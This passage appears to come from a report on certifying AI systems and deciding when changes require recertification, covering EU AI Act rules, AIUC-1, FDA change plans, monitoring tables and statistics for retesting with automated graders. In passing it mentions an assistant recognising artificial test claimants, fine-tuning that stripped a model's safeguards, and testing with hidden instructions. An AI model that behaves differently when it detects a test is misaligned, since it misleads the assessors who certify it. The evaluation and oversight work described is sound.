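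The most serious objection to recertification is that monitoring makes it unnecessary. Real conversations can't leak like a question set, they include people the assessor forgot, and they contain no artificial claimants for the assistant to recognise. Monitoring also finds problems much sooner. Suppose an update raises the disclosure rate to 2 in 1,000 conversations and the agency's software catches only half of the disclosures. At about 550 conversations a day, there would be roughly eight disclosures in a week, and the software would have a 98% chance of catching at least one. If nobody looked until the next annual assessment, there could be 400.

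The agency should therefore monitor the assistant, and good monitoring can justify longer gaps between full assessments. But monitoring finds failures only after they have affected someone, such as when an abusive former partner has already obtained an address. It also misses whatever its software was not built to detect. Claimants who received wrong advice may never complain, because they don't know it was wrong.

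Monitoring can also provide less evidence than it appears to. Under Eide and Holt's proposal, a robot earns greater independence through supervised work and loses it automatically if its record deteriorates. One illustrative level requires at least 400 hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur at random, a robot with twice the permitted rate would still have about a 41% chance of qualifying after exactly 400 hours. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated these thresholds.

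Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance. They also recommend that audit findings expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For the benefits assistant, the periodic assessments would include a new user study with claimants of limited literacy, because reading logs cannot replace such a study.

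## When a certificate expires and which changes end it early

A certificate needs an expiry date and a rule about which changes end it sooner. The benefits agency's certificate is a private arrangement, so no law sets either one. The agency and its assessor have to agree on both in their contract, and they can borrow from existing schemes.

### Certificate periods

| Certificate | Longest period | Checks before it expires |
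|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, AI in products (Annex I) | 5 years | Depends on the law on that product |
| EU AI Act, listed uses (Annex III) | 4 years | Periodic audits of the provider's quality management system |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 3 years | An audit at least once every calendar year |
| AIUC-1, for AI agents | 12 months | Technical tests at least every three months |

The periods in the first two rows are maximums from the European Commission's *Article 44*, and a notified body can choose a shorter one. The notified body can also extend a certificate at the provider's request, but Mishcon's *Article 44 Certificates* shows that every extension requires a re-assessment. The four-year limit matters mainly for biometrics, because providers of systems for the other listed uses assess themselves and receive no certificate. Their self-assessments don't expire, so only a change to the system can force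 a new one.

The three-year cycle comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, rather than from ISO/IEC 42001 itself. ISO/IEC 42006 supplements the general standard with requirements specific to AI, according to ISO (2025). The certifier makes its first surveillance visit within a year of the certification decision and carries out a full recertification audit before the three years are up. These visits sample the organisation's procedures and don't have to include a test of any product.

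The 12-month term for AIUC-1 certificates comes from *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by Fin, a company that sells AI customer-service agents. The scheme's owner confirms that reassessment is annual and that testing takes place every three months.

An assessor who wants to choose a period, and not just adopt a maximum, can start from the chance h that the system falls outside its limits unnoticed in any one month. If the assessor wants at least a 90% chance that the certificate is still true on its last day, the longest period in months is:

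t = ln(0.9) / ln(1 − h)

That gives about 3.5 months if h is 3%, 10 months if it is 1%, and 35 months if it is 0.3%. A four-year certificate would need h to be below about 0.22%. Nobody knows h for the benefits assistant, and estimating it takes a long time. Even if the assistant passed four quarterly tests in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of failing in each quarter would be 53%. The certificate's length is therefore a matter of judgement. One year is reasonable for the assistant, because the agency changes its benefit rates every April and has to rewrite many of the test questions then anyway.

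### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the only scheme in the table that requires new tests of the product between one certificate and the next. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures AI agents, launched it in 2025. The July 2026 version has 51 active requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Some are optional, including human review of high-risk outputs.

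AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, explains who does what. Outside auditors, whom AIUC accredits, assess the company's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews the auditor's findings and issues the certificate. With details from two of the audit firms, the process is roughly as follows:

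1. The company decides which agent to certify, and the assessors agree on the evidence they need.
2. The company supplies its policies, technical documents and test procedures, and closes any gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent for invented facts, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful answers, and tries to manipulate it with hidden instructions.
4. The auditor examines all the evidence, including production code, configuration and logs, and writes a report.
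5. AIUC reads the report and issues the certificate.

Sigman (2026) says in *What is AIUC-1?* that the whole process takes four to eight weeks. He works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors too. BSI, a British certifier, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that its part is to audit operational controls.

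The firms differ on who helps with step 2. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor does. Sigman writes that AIUC's team finds the gaps and works with the company to close them. If so, AIUC helps prepare the agent for a test that it then grades.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser sees a wider conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on the insurance if certified agents caused losses. That gives AIUC an incentive to be strict about harms that lead to insurance claims, but not about harms that don't, such as bad advice that nobody notices.

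The standard requires expert third parties to test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside its scope, invented facts, unsafe tool use and any other risks the customer has defined. It sets no maximum failure rate. Sensiba says an agent faces thousands of hostile prompts before it gets a certificate. The benefits agency would still have to ask how many failures AIUC tolerated and how many of the prompts were really different.

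The rules on changes are looser. The company must list which changes need formal approval, name an employee responsible for approving each kind, and test those changes internally before release. AIUC suggests listing new models, major changes to the agent's instructions, added or removed safeguards, and anything that moves test results by 10% in either direction. If the agency replaced its model the day after a quarterly test, outside testers might not see the new version for almost three months. The 10% figure is only an example, but it would suit this agency poorly, because the share of acceptable answers could fall from 92% to 84%, below the required 88%, without reaching the 10% threshold.

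Since June 2026, companies with the certificate have been able to display an AIUC-1 mark in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. An AIUC-1 certificate would give the agency regular outside tests for leaks and invented facts. It would not show whether claimants with limited literacy can follow the advice, and the agency would still have to check that staff open difficult cases.

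### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act relies less on frequent tests and more on identifying the changes that matter. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that has at least one of these effects:

- It affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight.
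- It modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same organisation keeps using it. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that can require one.

The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, whereas the article's definition covers only changes that do affect it. A recital helps to interpret a law but can't override it, so the narrower wording should prevail. In practice the difference may be small, because a provider that replaces a model can't tell whether compliance has changed without running many of the tests that a new assessment would require.

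Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system or its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The benefits assistant doesn't learn from its conversations, so this exception would not help the agency. But the definition of substantial modification excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, so planned updates to any system can be exempt.

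If a notified body issued the certificate, Annex VII requires the provider to tell that body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. It can also suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time.

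The definition covers only changes to the system. The certificate may no longer be true if attackers discover a new method or different people start using the assistant, even though nobody has modified the system.

### A recruitment system with five changes

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) is a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. Its *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition to invented cases. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and the vendor has had it assessed for that purpose.

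The retailer's human resources department starts using the system for a new purpose, judging existing employees for promotion. It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, because the Act lists promotion decisions as a separate high-risk use and the new data and video analysis could affect the system's performance and risks. Because the retailer made the change, it becomes the provider of the modified system and must have it assessed. The vendor must cooperate by providing information and technical access, but CERRE finds no clear duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the changes.

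CERRE does not reach a conclusion on the other changes, and cites them as examples of where official guidance is needed. The European Commission's AI Office was still preparing that guidance in June 2026.

**More jobs.** The retailer uses the unchanged system for every job it advertises. CERRE calls this case ambiguous because the system is still used for recruitment. It seems to me similar to the promotion case in an important respect, because the vendor assessed the system only for entry-level shop work, and a profile that suits a shop assistant is little help in judging an accountant.

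**Routine retraining.** The department retrains the model on the last 12 months of applications. The data is of the same kind, but accuracy may change differently for different groups. Suppose the model was 85% accurate for every group. After retraining, it is 80% accurate for applicants over 50, who are a tenth of the total, and 86% accurate for the rest. Overall accuracy has risen to 85.4%, so a provider that checked only the average would see an improvement. The vendor could plan for retraining in the initial assessment if it sets a minimum accuracy for each group and somebody checks after every retraining that the model meets it.

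**Changed cut-off.** The department lowers the score that applicants need to reach the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides. Nobody has altered the code or the training data, but the effect on applicants can be large. Suppose scores follow a normal curve, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation below the other's:

| Cut-off | Shortlisted, higher-scoring group | Shortlisted, lower-scoring group | Ratio | Gap |
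|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above the higher group's average | 15.9% | 11.5% | 0.73 | 4.4 points |
| At the higher group's average | 50.0% | 42.1% | 0.84 | 7.9 points |

Lowering the cut-off makes the system fairer as measured by the ratio but less fair as measured by the gap, so whether the change affects compliance depends on which measure the provider chose beforehand. The simplest solution is for the vendor to test a range of cut-offs and prevent customers from choosing one outside it.

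Suppose a vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath its system with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly. The swap should count as substantial unless the initial assessment set out the tests that a new model has to pass. A sentence allowing "newer versions" is not enough, because it covers the replacement but not how the new model behaves.

CERRE points out that a provider can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but saves work later. Providers may be tempted to describe many future changes and test few of them, so an assessor should accept a change as planned only if the provider can show the evidence for it.

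### A hospital where one update affects four systems

In CERRE's second case, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it recommends doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and sounds the alarm sooner for those System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

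The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change plan declared in advance covers the update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But Systems B and C may now receive scores outside the range for which their vendors validated them, and their performance may get worse even though they haven't changed.

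Suppose System C catches 95% of deteriorating patients at the sensitive setting it uses for high-risk patients, and 80% at the less sensitive setting it uses for low-risk ones. The update moves 200 elderly patients from high risk to low risk, and 10 of them deteriorate. On average, System C would miss 2 of the 10, up from 0.5 before the update. System D might then assign those patients to ordinary beds or suggest sending them home. The patients could be worse off even if every new risk score is more accurate than the old one.

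The Act doesn't make clear who is responsible, since every vendor followed the rules. The hospital is best placed to notice the problem, because only it can see all four systems. It could run the old and new versions of System A on the same recent patients, count how many patients change category, and ask the other vendors whether their systems can handle the difference. It would need contracts that guarantee it notice of the update and enough time to do this. The benefits agency has the same problem on a smaller scale if one company supplies its model and another supplies the component that sorts difficult cases.

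Small updates can also add up within one system. Suppose five updates each reduce the share of acceptable answers by one point, taking it from 92% to 87%. The assessor's estimate has a margin of error of more than two points, so comparing each version with the previous one would probably reveal no problem, although the assistant now fails. The assessor should therefore compare every new version with the certified one. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification, but warns that these would add to the burden on companies. The burden seems justified here, because otherwise a provider could replace an entire system in small steps without ever needing a new assessment.

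### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a more developed method for planned changes. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

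- **A description of the modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- **A modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the standard that the new version must meet.
- **An impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks.

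An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists how to move the probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI in medical devices, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan to incorporate future modifications.

The benefits assistant's yearly rate update would suit such a plan. The description would limit the change to the amounts and thresholds in the rulebook. The protocol could require the assistant to answer at least 99% of 500 test questions correctly, judged against answers that caseworkers have recalculated, and require a way to restore the old version within an hour. The impact assessment would cover the risk that an old amount remains in the assistant's instructions.

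A plan lets the agency make improvements quickly, and requires it to consider how an update could go wrong before it is in a hurry to release one. But the assessor has to approve tests for a version that doesn't exist yet, and those tests may be too easy by the time the agency uses them, or miss a new kind of failure. The risk of error also grows with each update. If a protocol has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable update, and the agency submits 20 such updates over several years, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. A plan should therefore have its own expiry date, and the hospital case shows that it should also cover any other systems that use the output.

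### Certifying the update process

Guideline TR-03185 from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security sets security requirements for how software makers plan, develop, release and update their software. A certificate based on it covers this process, so a new release doesn't end the certificate.

This is very useful for security. A company can fix a dangerous fault the day it discovers it, without waiting for an assessor, and one certificate can cover many products. It also directs attention to the people and procedures that will handle future faults.

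As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company can follow a good process and still release a bad product. This risk is greater with AI. In ordinary software, a reviewer can read the changed code and work out much of what it does, but when a supplier replaces a language model, there is no comparable list of changes. A process certificate would be good evidence that the agency tests each new model before release, but it wouldn't show that the latest model meets the 88% requirement. The agency could sensibly use process certification for routine security updates and require test results for anything that changes the assistant's answers.

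### General-purpose models

All these approaches compare a changed system with one already assessed for a particular use. General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so there is often nothing to compare them with. In an example from CERRE, a company buys a general assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff start using it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates. Nobody has changed the software or decided to use AI in recruitment, and it is unclear whether the company now has a high-risk system. The problem is harder still when an agent takes on such a task by itself while pursuing a broader goal.

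The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a different point of comparison. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Developers who sign it must explain, in a report to the AI Office, why a model's risks are acceptable. They then have to evaluate the model again at several points:

- **At trigger points that the developer sets in advance.** These can depend on time, the amount of computing used in training, the stage of development, or how many people have access. The evaluations can be lighter and automated.
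- **When the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has seriously undermined its explanation.** Examples are further training, new tools, a larger computing budget, a different use, a serious incident, or evidence that the earlier tests were unreliable. The developer must carry out a full risk assessment and update its report. If it is changing the model deliberately, it must finish both before it releases the change.
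- **At least every six months, for its most capable models on the market.** The developer must send the AI Office an updated report, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

These triggers are broader than the definition of substantial modification because they include incidents and flaws in the tests as well as changes to the model. But the developer judges whether its explanation still holds. The code also concerns large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a model could pass every renewed evaluation and still become worse at explaining housing benefit. The reports go to the AI Office, and the agency probably won't see them in full.

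Companies that modify somebody else's model can also take on the developer's duties. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Commission set a relatively high threshold, based on computing power, and expects few companies to reach it. The usual guide is a third of the computing used to train the original model. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. The fine-tuning that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards would have been far below the threshold.

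### Periodic reviews, reviews after events and continuous monitoring

Brundage and colleagues describe three kinds of check: periodic in-depth reviews, reviews after events, and continuous automated monitoring. An assessor putting these into practice can get ideas from AIUC-1, which is strong on periodic tests, and from the AI Act, which is strong on events.

For the benefits assistant, the periodic review would be the yearly recertification. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board has a better list of events than AIUC-1 itself. It includes changes to the model, instructions, data, tools, permissions, human oversight and users. It also includes events outside the system, such as new threats, a serious near miss, declining performance or the discovery of a new capability. AIUC offered the list as advice to financial institutions, and AIUC-1 doesn't require companies to follow it.

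The monitoring should watch the five assumptions on the certificate:

| Assumption | Automated check | What starts a review |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' questions will resemble last year's | Weekly share of enquiries by benefit, family situation and type of work | Self-employed people make up more than 15% of enquiries |
| Real disclosures are no harder to detect than planted ones | The detection software re-examines every disclosure that staff confirm | It misses one |
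| Case files identify joint claims correctly | A nightly search for files that contain two adults but are not marked as joint | The assistant has answered questions about such a file |
| The supplier does not change the model without notice | Version records and a daily set of check questions | The version changes, or the answers move outside their usual range |
| The agency staffs the queue every working day | Time until staff open each difficult case | More than 1 case in 100 in a month waits longer than one working day |

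The 15% limit in the first row leaves some time to act before self-employed people reach 18% of enquiries, the level at which the assistant would fall below 88%.

Automated checks will also raise false alarms. If each of five daily checks raised one on 1% of days, the agency would get about 18 a year. A named person should therefore investigate each alarm quickly, and the certificate should lapse, at least in part, only if that person confirms that an assumption has failed. AIUC recommends recording whether a system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. With these categories, the agency could keep the assistant running for ordinary enquiries while sending joint claims to staff.

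### Sorting five changes to the benefits assistant

The agency should record every change, including the date, the reason and who approved it. To decide what else a change requires, the agency and the assessor can ask four questions in order:

1. Does the change take the assistant outside the use on the certificate? If so, recertify.
2. Does an approved plan cover the change, and has the new version passed the plan's tests? If so, log it.
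3. Could the change affect any of the four requirements or five assumptions? If not, log it.
4. Can the assessor show that some of the requirements are unaffected? If so, retest the others. If not, recertify.

The assessor should answer the third and fourth questions, because the agency has an interest in finding that little has changed. An urgent security fix can be installed before anyone has answered them, with the certificate marked conditional until the tests are complete.

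| Change | Decided at | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency loads the new benefit rates in April, and the assistant passes the tests in the plan | Question 2 | Log | The assessor approved this change and its tests in advance |
| Engineers add a filter to stop a phrase that makes the assistant reveal addresses | Question 4 | Retest in part | It could let other disclosures through or remove addresses that claimants need, but it doesn't affect how staff handle the queue |
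| The assistant can now look up the income of everyone in a household | Question 4 | Retest in part | It can open more people's files and gives different answers about payments, but staff receive difficult cases as before |
| The supplier replaces the October 2026 model with a new one | Question 4 | Recertify | It could change any answer, as well as which cases the assistant considers difficult |
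| The assistant starts telling claimants whether they qualify | Question 1 | Recertify | The certificate covers explaining the rules, and the agency must also check again whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act |

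## Retesting a changed system

Recertifying the assistant after the supplier replaces its model takes six steps:

1. List everything that has changed since the certified version.
2. Run the automated tests on the old and new versions with the same inputs.
3. Add tests that neither the agency nor the supplier has seen.
4. Have caseworkers mark a fresh random sample of the new version's answers.
5. Have people look for failures that the old version didn't have.
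6. Decide again, using the certificate's minimums and only the evidence that still applies.

CERRE suggests that changes usually occur in four layers, which are the model, the system around it (such as tools, data sources and instructions), the safeguards, and the organisation that oversees them. A new model often leads to changes in the other layers. Engineers may rewrite the instructions to suit it, or loosen a filter that it no longer seems to need. If they make all these changes at once and the results get worse, they won't know which one to undo.

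The second step is impossible if the supplier has already switched off the old model. The old model's saved answers are an adequate substitute in tests that use single questions, but not in tests that use conversations, because a claimant's next message depends on the last reply. The agency's contract should therefore require the supplier to keep the old model available until the retest is over.

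People looking for new failures can start with the questions the two versions answer differently. Red teamers should also try attacks that only the new version makes possible, such as attacks through a tool the old version couldn't use.

### Evidence that carries over

According to CERRE, the "Blue Guide", the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, doesn't require anyone to repeat tests or produce new documentation for aspects of a product that a change doesn't affect, even when the change requires a full new conformity assessment. Whoever makes the change has to show which aspects are unaffected. The guide is not binding and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), has not been updated for a number of years, but the agency and its assessor could write the same rule into their contract.

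The rule that only affected functions need retesting is easy to apply to a lift. If the manufacturer fits a new control panel, an engineer can trace the wiring and show that the brakes work as before. But in a benefits assistant, a single language model explains the rules, decides when to pass a case to staff, and chooses whether to mention a partner's address. Nobody can trace which of these functions a new model changes. The only way to show that a function is unaffected is to test it, which is the work the rule is supposed to avoid.

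The rule works better for parts that are separate from the model. For instance, the filter that removes addresses acts on an answer after the model has written it. Software can run 10,000 saved answers through the filter and list the ones that change. The rest are unchanged, so the caseworkers' marks for them still apply.

A quick test can also show whether evidence from a slower study is still valid. The interviews about the staff queue remain useful if the new model forwards about as many cases as the old one did, and the same kinds. If it forwards twice as many, the same staff may no longer be able to open them all within a day. No quick test can show whether the study of claimants with limited literacy still holds, because a new model may word every answer differently.

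### Old marks and more persuasive mistakes

It is tempting to save money by reusing the caseworkers' old marks to correct the automated grader. The earlier, uncertified version of the assistant shows what can go wrong. Its true rate of acceptable answers was 85%, and the grader had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60. Suppose a new model reduces the true rate to 80% but writes more persuasive mistakes, so that specificity falls to 0.40. The grader's pass rate then rises:

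p = 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.904

The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates gives:

t = (0.904 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.58 = 0.869

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 85% | 80% |
| Grader's pass rate | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| Rogan-Gladen, old marks | 85% | 86.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference, 400 fresh marks | 85% ± 2.8 points | 80% ± 3.5 points |

A five-point fall looks like a rise of almost two points. Prediction-powered inference with old marks would do no better, because it would subtract the old average error of 4.3 points from 90.4% and give 86.1%. With fresh marks, the whole interval is well below the required 88%.

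The same change could also let a failing assistant keep its certificate. If the true rate fell from 92% in the certified version to 86% in the new one, and specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.40, the estimate for the new version based on the old marks would be 90.8%.

Lee and colleagues defend using marks from a different mix of answers, but that works only if the grader's errors depend solely on whether an answer is right, and not on who wrote it or how. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the resulting error for large samples:

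error = [t × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − t) × (change in specificity)] / J

Here t is the new version's true rate, and J is Youden's J for the version the marks came from. In the example, sensitivity doesn't change and specificity falls by 0.20, so the error is 0.20 × 0.20 / 0.58, or 6.9 points, which is the gap between 80% and 86.9%.

### Fiedler's comparison of two models

Fiedler first studied the problem in simulations where one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other. In one series, he lowered the grader's J while keeping it 0.05 higher for one model than for the other. Even at moderate values of J, the 95% intervals from a shared calibration set contained the true difference less than 95% of the time, and they contained it less often as J fell. In another series, he kept J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. When the gap reached 0.3, correcting with shared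 marks was worse than not correcting. PPI++, the tuned form of prediction-powered inference, used marks from both models, and its intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time throughout.

He then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with a known answer key. The two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer. He used a random third of the questions for calibration. For the shared correction, Fiedler treated Qwen as the existing model, which already had marks, and Gemma 3 as a challenger with none. An agency that reuses its old marks for a new model is in the same position.

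The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns use the same number of marks.

| Subject and grader | J for Qwen / Gemma 3 | True difference | Uncorrected | Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's marks only | PPI++, marks from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.52 / 0.40 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
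| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 / 0.64 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.38 / 0.09 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 / 0.18 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but the shared marks made it look 22 to 33 points worse, with intervals far from zero. The main cause was that Mistral Large's sensitivity differed between the two models. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. This error was in the opposite direction from the one in the benefits example and would have led an agency to reject an improvement.

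When the Rogan-Gladen correction used each model's own marks, it no longer gave the confident wrong answer, but its intervals for biology were about 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the size. That may be partly bad luck, because the experiment used only one random split of the questions.

In biology, the difference in J between the two models was at least a warning sign. It was −0.29 for one grader and −0.35 for the other, and both intervals excluded zero. In maths, the differences were only −0.12 and −0.03, and both intervals included zero, but using the shared marks still led to a confident wrong conclusion. The result was similar in engineering, one of two further subjects. With Mistral Large, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared marks gave a difference of 20.8 points between the models when the true difference was 1.2.

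An assessor who looks only at J can miss some of these problems, because J adds sensitivity and specificity together. With Mistral Large, sensitivity differed clearly between the two models in maths, and specificity differed clearly in engineering. Checking the two measures separately would have caught both cases, but not the maths result with Gemma 4 31B, where neither measure differed clearly.

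A comparison between two models can also be correct when both scores are wrong. In law, Mistral Large's uncorrected scores put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true gap of 2.6. But Mistral Large scored the two models at 72% and 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%, and the gap was accurate only because the two errors happened to be almost equal.

### Real upgrades of coding agents

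Fiedler's models were small and came from different companies, so they are an imperfect guide to an update from one supplier. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied actual upgrades, using 35 published sets of results from AI agents that fix software bugs. The 20 comparisons included successive versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus. Three language models graded the fixes for 250 problems, and the software's own tests showed which fixes worked.

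The graders accepted failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents. On the same problems, they accepted failures from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than failures from the weaker half. This supports the worry about persuasive mistakes, but a correlation across agents doesn't prove that making an agent more capable causes graders to accept more of its failures. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another agent.

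Estimates of the difference between two versions were off by 3.8 points on average with uncorrected grades, and by 19.5 points when the grades were corrected with error rates from the old version. Part of the increase is sampling noise, which the correction magnifies. On a separate set of tasks for web-browsing agents, correcting with old error rates raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. For these tasks, Li also simulated graders whose error rates did not depend on the agent. None of the simulations did as badly as the real graders, which suggests that noise alone does not explain the increase.

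Uncorrected grades are also unsafe to rely on. One change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered its true success rate by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to +4.4), but two graders' scores showed clear improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points. In 8 of 60 cases, a grader's scores showed an improvement that the software tests could not confirm. No grader's scores showed a clear improvement where the tests showed a clear decline.

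### When old marks may be reused

Checking whether old marks still apply requires new marks, and a small sample may miss a real change. If caseworkers marked 100 answers from the new version in the benefits example, about 20 would be unacceptable. Comparing those 20 with the 60 unacceptable answers in the old calibration set would miss the fall in specificity from 0.60 to 0.40 about two times in three. Even with 400 new marks, the comparison would miss it about a third of the time.

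Small changes in sensitivity matter more for a system that is usually right. By Fiedler's formula, a true rate of 88% would look like 90% if specificity fell by about 10 points or sensitivity rose by only 1.3 points. Measuring sensitivity to within 1.3 points would take more than 400 marks on acceptable answers alone, so the check would take at least as much work as collecting a fresh calibration set.

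Fiedler treats J and the difference in J as warning signs, not as a test that a grader can pass. A workable rule for the assessor would be:

- **If only the grader has changed,** keep the old marks and have the new grader mark the same answers.
- **If the new version gives exactly the same answer as before,** keep the mark for that answer, unless the benefit rules have changed.
- **If the answers have changed,** get fresh marks for a random sample. Add the old marks only if J is reasonably high for both versions, neither sensitivity nor specificity has clearly changed, and even the largest changes that the data allow would not affect the decision.
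- **If the same version is back for another check,** its own marks can be reused while its users, their questions and the rules stay much the same.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), an old and a new grader each marked a fixed set of 48 answers three times, for a total of 288 calls. People had already marked the same answers. When the new grader was a more expensive model from the same company, this was enough to show that its scores needed recalibrating. But as Li points out, a fixed set of answers can reveal only changes in the grader. If the assistant starts making mistakes that the grader doesn't notice, the test will miss them because none of those mistakes are in the set.

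### Comparing versions on the same questions

To find out whether an update has made the assistant better or worse, the assessor should give both versions the same questions. If each version gets a separate sample, one may get more of the hard questions by chance.

Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a small worked example with 20 problems. Both methods solve 7 and both fail on 4. Of the other 9, the new method solves 8 and the old method solves 1, so the new method's accuracy is higher by (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points. If each method were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 9 problems, the probability of a split at least this lopsided would be about 4%, according to McNemar's test, the standard test for such data.

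The saving can be large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard and found that the paired method needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the usual formula for separate samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the number of questions is:

n = 7.85 × [b + f − (b − f)²] / (b − f)²

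Here b is the share of answers the new version breaks, and f is the share it fixes. Suppose an update breaks 7% of the assistant's answers and fixes 3%, so that the acceptable rate falls from 92% to 88%. The assessor needs 483 questions, which means 966 answers for caseworkers to mark, taking about 80 hours. Testing each version on a separate sample would take 880 questions per version and nearly 147 hours.

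Some calculators make it easy to get the sample size wrong. In Kotawala's example, two models score 65% and 60%, their results have a correlation of 0.3, and the correct sample size is 1,028. With three of the five formulas and tools he examined, a user who takes the figure for separate samples and applies the usual discount for pairing gets 515.

Versions that perform similarly may be hard to tell apart even with a very large test. Kotawala looked at the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close for a test of that size to separate reliably, and the number rose to six after he allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

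The caseworkers should mark both versions' answers in one shuffled batch, without knowing which version wrote each answer. If the new marks were compared with last year's instead, a difference could reflect a change in the caseworkers' standards as well as a change in the assistant. The assessor should also run the old version twice, to see how much its answers vary by chance. If the old version "breaks" 3% of its own answers on the second run, a similar rate in the new version is not a reason for concern.

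An automated grader does little to reduce the amount of human checking needed. For 80 tasks that people checked in both versions, Li calculated that adding the grader's marks would narrow the interval by only 5%. Two versions usually succeed on the same tasks, so the grader has few differences to detect.
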